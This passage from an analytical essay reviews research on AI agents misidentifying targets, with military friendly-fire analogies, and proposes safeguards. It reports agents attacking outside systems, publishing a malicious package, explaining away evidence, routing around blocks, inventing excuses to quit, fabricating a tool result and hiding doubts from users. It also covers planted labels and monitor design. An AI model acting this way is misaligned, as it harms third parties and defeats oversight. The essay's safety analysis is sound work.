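The evidence for automation bias is stronger. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search tool, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They planted plausible errors in what these tools returned. On average the agents repeated the false content in 68 per cent of the search runs where it appeared, 40 per cent of the summary runs and 36 per cent of the code runs.

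Trusting a search engine on a recent event is sensible, so the results are more telling for questions the models had answered correctly without a tool. On those questions, they replaced the right answer with the tool's wrong one in 56, 27 and 34 per cent of cases respectively. All 14 models had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several named Albert II after seeing the altered results. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, still adopted roughly half the false search results.

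The agents had often noticed the problem. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in about nine in ten of the runs where they adopted a wrong calculation, and wrote down the correct value in about two-thirds or more of them. Across search and code, agents warned the user in only 4.2 per cent of the answers that repeated a false result. A person relying on such an agent would therefore usually see a confident label without the doubts in its reasoning.

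Where a label seems to come from also matters. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40 per cent of wrong calculations when their own code tool returned them, but only 2 per cent when a user supplied the same output. With search results, the source made little difference. The conditions differed in more than the source, because the models had tools in only one of them.

It is unclear whether more capable models will defer less to their tools. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer errors, though not with every tool. But in *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents built on stronger models copied more of the output of a graph neural network, which classifies items by their links to other items. A network that labels people by their contacts would be a similar kind of tool, although the study used only public sets of academic papers and web pages.

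A tool that makes persistent errors can be worse than no tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that an agent given misleading feedback can perform worse than the same agent given none.

Agents also defer to people. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that models often give way to users' false claims under repeated pushback, and that the errors build up over a conversation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents damage correct work after a false accusation. Flattery need not be the cause, since *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often adopt a claim whether or not it is the user's own, and side more often with an apparently reliable source when it contradicts the user. An agent may therefore believe a wrong entry in an official-looking database over a user who says the building is now a school.

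### Holding to a story

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly explained away signs that it was on the real internet, while copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding history mostly interpreted it correctly. This is the best counterpart to scenario fulfilment on record. Anthropic also replayed the stage at which a separate internal research model had wrongly decided that the internet was a replica, and that model reached the same conclusion in 75 per cent of replays.

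Xiao and Yu found a milder form under controlled conditions. They gave nine models a record of ten earlier searches that led nowhere. Eight were less likely to change approach than after an equally long record of neutral searches. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, changed approach in 87 per cent of runs after the neutral record but in only 23.5 per cent after the unsuccessful searches.

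Describing the failed work as another assistant's made no detectable difference. Psychologists attribute people's reluctance to abandon a failing course partly to personal responsibility for choosing it. The models instead seem to continue because of what is in the record, regardless of who wrote it. If so, handing a case to a new agent along with the old agent's notes would not give the case a fresh start.

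Changing an agent's belief may not change its action either. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked models as they reasoned about moves in simple grid worlds. The models' choices became more definite around a point of commitment, and their reported uncertainty fell near it, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in their preferred actions. Mythos 5's behavior was consistent with this. When it saw stronger signs that its situation was real, it admitted doubts but did not stop.

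Newer models appear less prone to this. Anthropic tested each model five times on each of 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. Anthropic was testing its own models, and the scenarios involved hacking tasks. No published experiment shows how firmly an agent would hold to the belief that a particular man is a militant.

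There is less evidence that AI agents show scenario fulfilment in the narrow sense, where someone sees a climbing aircraft and reports a descending one. The Qwen models that wrote the right number and then gave the wrong one came closest, but they seem to have deferred to a tool rather than misread anything.

### Haste without fear

An agent does not experience physical stress or fatigue, but it can run out of computing time, steps or money. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reviews tests in which models did worse with more reasoning effort when a simulated clock was running, and others in which models under time pressure stopped reasoning and answered wrongly. Like the Patriot crews, an agent that must classify an object in seconds has to choose between a late answer and a poorly checked one.

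Urgent wording can affect a model more than the time it has left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating models that were repeatedly reminded to act with urgency closed more deals than models that could see a countdown. An agent might hurry because a message sounds urgent, even when it has hours to spare.

The task can also put pressure on an agent. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that agents break rules they understand when the permitted actions become burdensome, slow or impossible. This is consistent with the behavior of the agents that attacked outside systems after losing their intended target. Better labels would not have removed that pressure.

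The greater danger is that the agent acts too fast for people to step in. Anthropic says the runs in its incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, so it averaged one every 19 to 65 seconds. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, and a supervisor who spent that long on each action would have needed more than ten hours for that one run. Hundreds of agents working at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face, would need hundreds of such supervisors.

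### Copies and planted labels

Two air defence crews in 2003 could make the same error because they had the same radar picture or training course. Copies of one AI model share nearly everything, and different models also have much in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two sets of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set and 60 per cent on the other, at least about double the baseline rate. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often.

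Voting is therefore a weak safeguard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. The vote did not always select that answer because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

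*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If every pair's errors have correlation *r* and the forecasters are equally accurate, averaging *n* of them is equivalent to averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent forecasters. Three models at 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people at 0.2. Adding more models at 0.77 could not raise the total above 1.3.

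Copies of the same model differ when their histories differ, so a fresh copy can sometimes catch what the original explained away. A correction to a shared model also reaches every copy, whereas the US Army had to retrain its Patriot crews.

Outsiders can also write what an agent reads. *PROVISO* counts tool results, documents, messages, web pages and skill packages among an agent's external observations, and somebody can plant a false label in any of them that could mark a protected person as a legitimate target or a hostile system as protected. Soldiers face lures too, but one planted page could mislead every agent that reads it.

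Labelling sources as unreliable helps only a little. When Yang and colleagues told agents to take reliability labels into account, a "Low" label on false search results reduced their adoption from 75 to 70 per cent. It seems safer for an agent to accept permission to cause harm only through a channel outsiders cannot edit, and to treat everything else it reads as a claim to check.

### Treating the unknown as protected

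Researchers have tested parts of the safeguards that the cases suggest, mostly on software tasks, so their value for protecting people is an inference.

The most direct safeguard is to reverse the Gulf default and forbid an agent to harm anyone until it has positive evidence that it is allowed to. That evidence should cover permission as well as identity, because Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company and attacked it anyway.

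This default makes an agent slower and leaves work undone. Suppose an agent has to delete the 990 abandoned accounts from a list of 1,000, and the other ten belong to active users. If it deletes only the accounts it can prove are abandoned, and it can prove this for 70 per cent of them, it deletes 693 and leaves 307 for a person to review. If it instead deletes every account without visible signs of use, and three of the active users show none, it wrongly deletes three accounts. If each review takes a minute, the cautious default takes about 100 minutes of a person's time for each wrongful deletion it prevents. That time is well spent if the accounts hold medical records, but it is too much if they hold old game scores.

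Caution may have less of a downside where evidence is easy to get. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some requests had a complication that related records could reveal. The three newest Claude and GPT models carried out every request without a complication. In the counted cases with one, they opened the related records 86 to 100 per cent of the time and never carried out the request. Older agents did worse. In one set of runs, 63 per cent of the final messages Qwen3.5-27B wrote after going ahead with an irreversible cancellation mentioned another matching record.

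A stronger objection is that anyone could stop the agent by claiming protected status. If the claim always works, every attacker will make it, and it will soon be useless as evidence. But refusing to believe any such claim repeats the reasoning of the soldiers who discounted the calls for help in Shejaiya. As a middle course, the agent could suspend only the harmful act against that one party and continue its other work while it checks the claim against a source the claimant cannot edit. An attacker could still flood the checkers with false claims. At two minutes each, 10,000 claims would take one person 333 hours to check.

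An agent defending a hospital's network cannot wait for proof that a suspicious connection belongs to an attacker. But it could cut it off for ten minutes, which would do little harm if the connection turned out to be a doctor's.

### A check that has not seen the first conclusion

The second Patriot battery near Karbala saw the same false track as the first and agreed with it. A useful checker for an agent would receive the raw evidence and a list of what the agent is allowed to act on, but not the agent's interpretation of the situation. The Mythos 5 record supports this, since a monitor flagged far more of the model's actions when researchers withheld the model's reasoning from it.

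A legitimate deletion can look like sabotage to a checker that has no information about the request. Anthropic does not use its product safeguards in hacking tests because they flag too much. One of those safeguards reviews each action its coding agent proposes before the action runs. Applied afterwards to the incidents, it would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. Mythos 5 often tried another route after a block. The safeguard asks the user after three refusals in a row, which reserves human attention for the runs that most need it.

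A checker that is the same model as the agent may also share its errors. Giving the checker different evidence seems to matter more than using a different model, because fresh copies of Mythos 5 did well with the same weights. But a fresh copy would probably repeat an error that lies in the model itself, such as the wrong answers that many models chose on Colombian law.

Asking the agent to check itself is easier but less effective. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare tool results with what they already knew. The models then adopted false search results 68 per cent of the time, down from 75, but their accuracy when the results were correct fell from 94 to 91 per cent. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool use did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered adoption of false results only to 70 per cent.

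### A delay before irreversible acts

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a reader can discard a chatbot's mistake, but an agent's early irreversible action limits every later correction. The natural place for a delay is the commitment point, which *PROVISO* defines as the moment after the model proposes an action and before the software runs it.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a working system in which developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks a person before it uploads a file, scrolls a page without asking, and uses a language model to judge uncertain cases such as clicking a button. This reduces the number of questions, but a button that sends money looks much like one that opens a menu, and the model can misjudge it in the same way as the agent.

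Delay helps only if somebody uses it to get new evidence. Mythos 5 decided to publish its malicious package around its 70th action and published it around the 1,400th. Nobody was watching, and in between it admitted doubt less and less. A delay would work better if the agent had to use it to look for evidence that would differ if the target were protected. The Tornado's flight path was about to provide such evidence.

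Waiting can also do harm. *Late but Valuable* gives the example of a laboratory, where a chemical reaction or cell culture keeps changing while a slow model is still working. In air defence, a delay could kill the people the system is meant to protect, so a designer would have to rely more on good classification beforehand.

### A standing right to object

The Navy blamed the Gettysburg shootdown partly on a crew that did not object forcefully enough. An agent's equivalent of a right to object is an option to stop and report a problem without penalty. Anthropic's internal research model always took that option soon after losing its target, but took it in only 40 per cent of reruns that began while it was debating whether the internet was real. The option therefore helps less once the agent has started to invent reasons to continue.

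Some agents object without being specially set up to do so. In a disaster-relief task, *AgentAbstain* (2026) removed a checking tool that the agent had been told it must use. Claude Opus 4.7 listed the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to continue. Another agent made up a result without calling any tool.

The objection to letting agents stop a task is that they would do so to avoid hard work. Anthropic's review of milder biased reasoning during Mythos 5's training gives this objection some support, because 18.6 per cent of the flagged episodes were invented excuses for giving up. A reviewer could sample the reasons agents give for stopping and return the task when a reason is false. This takes staff time, but the harm from wrongly abandoning a task is usually easier to repair than the harm from wrongly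 attacking a company.

Other people, including anyone the agent is about to harm, should also have the right to object. But if agents damage correct work when falsely accused, an outside objection should only pause the agent, and the agent should not undo anything until someone has examined the evidence.

### Naming the evidence that would change the label

Before a harmful act, an agent could write down what it would expect to see if its identification were wrong, and then look for it. A dissenting reviewer could have done this in Kabul.

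The closest experiment tested an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. Xiao and Yu gave it to models that had received a wrong suggestion. Accuracy rose by 30 percentage points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, did not change for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though MiniMax opened more of the contrary documents. A developer would therefore need to test the instruction on each model before relying on it.

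The agent also should not decide whether its own condition for stopping has been met. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. Of 300 answers, 225 were no, but in 210 of those cases the model continued, usually because it either argued that the target was simulated or narrowed what it was doing. A fresh copy given only the stated condition and the new evidence would be harder to persuade.

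Stating conditions takes time, and an agent can satisfy the rule with a condition that nothing could ever meet. If the conditions become public, an attacker can fake the evidence that would clear him. Operators could keep the exact conditions private, but then the people the agent might harm would not know how to prove that they are protected.
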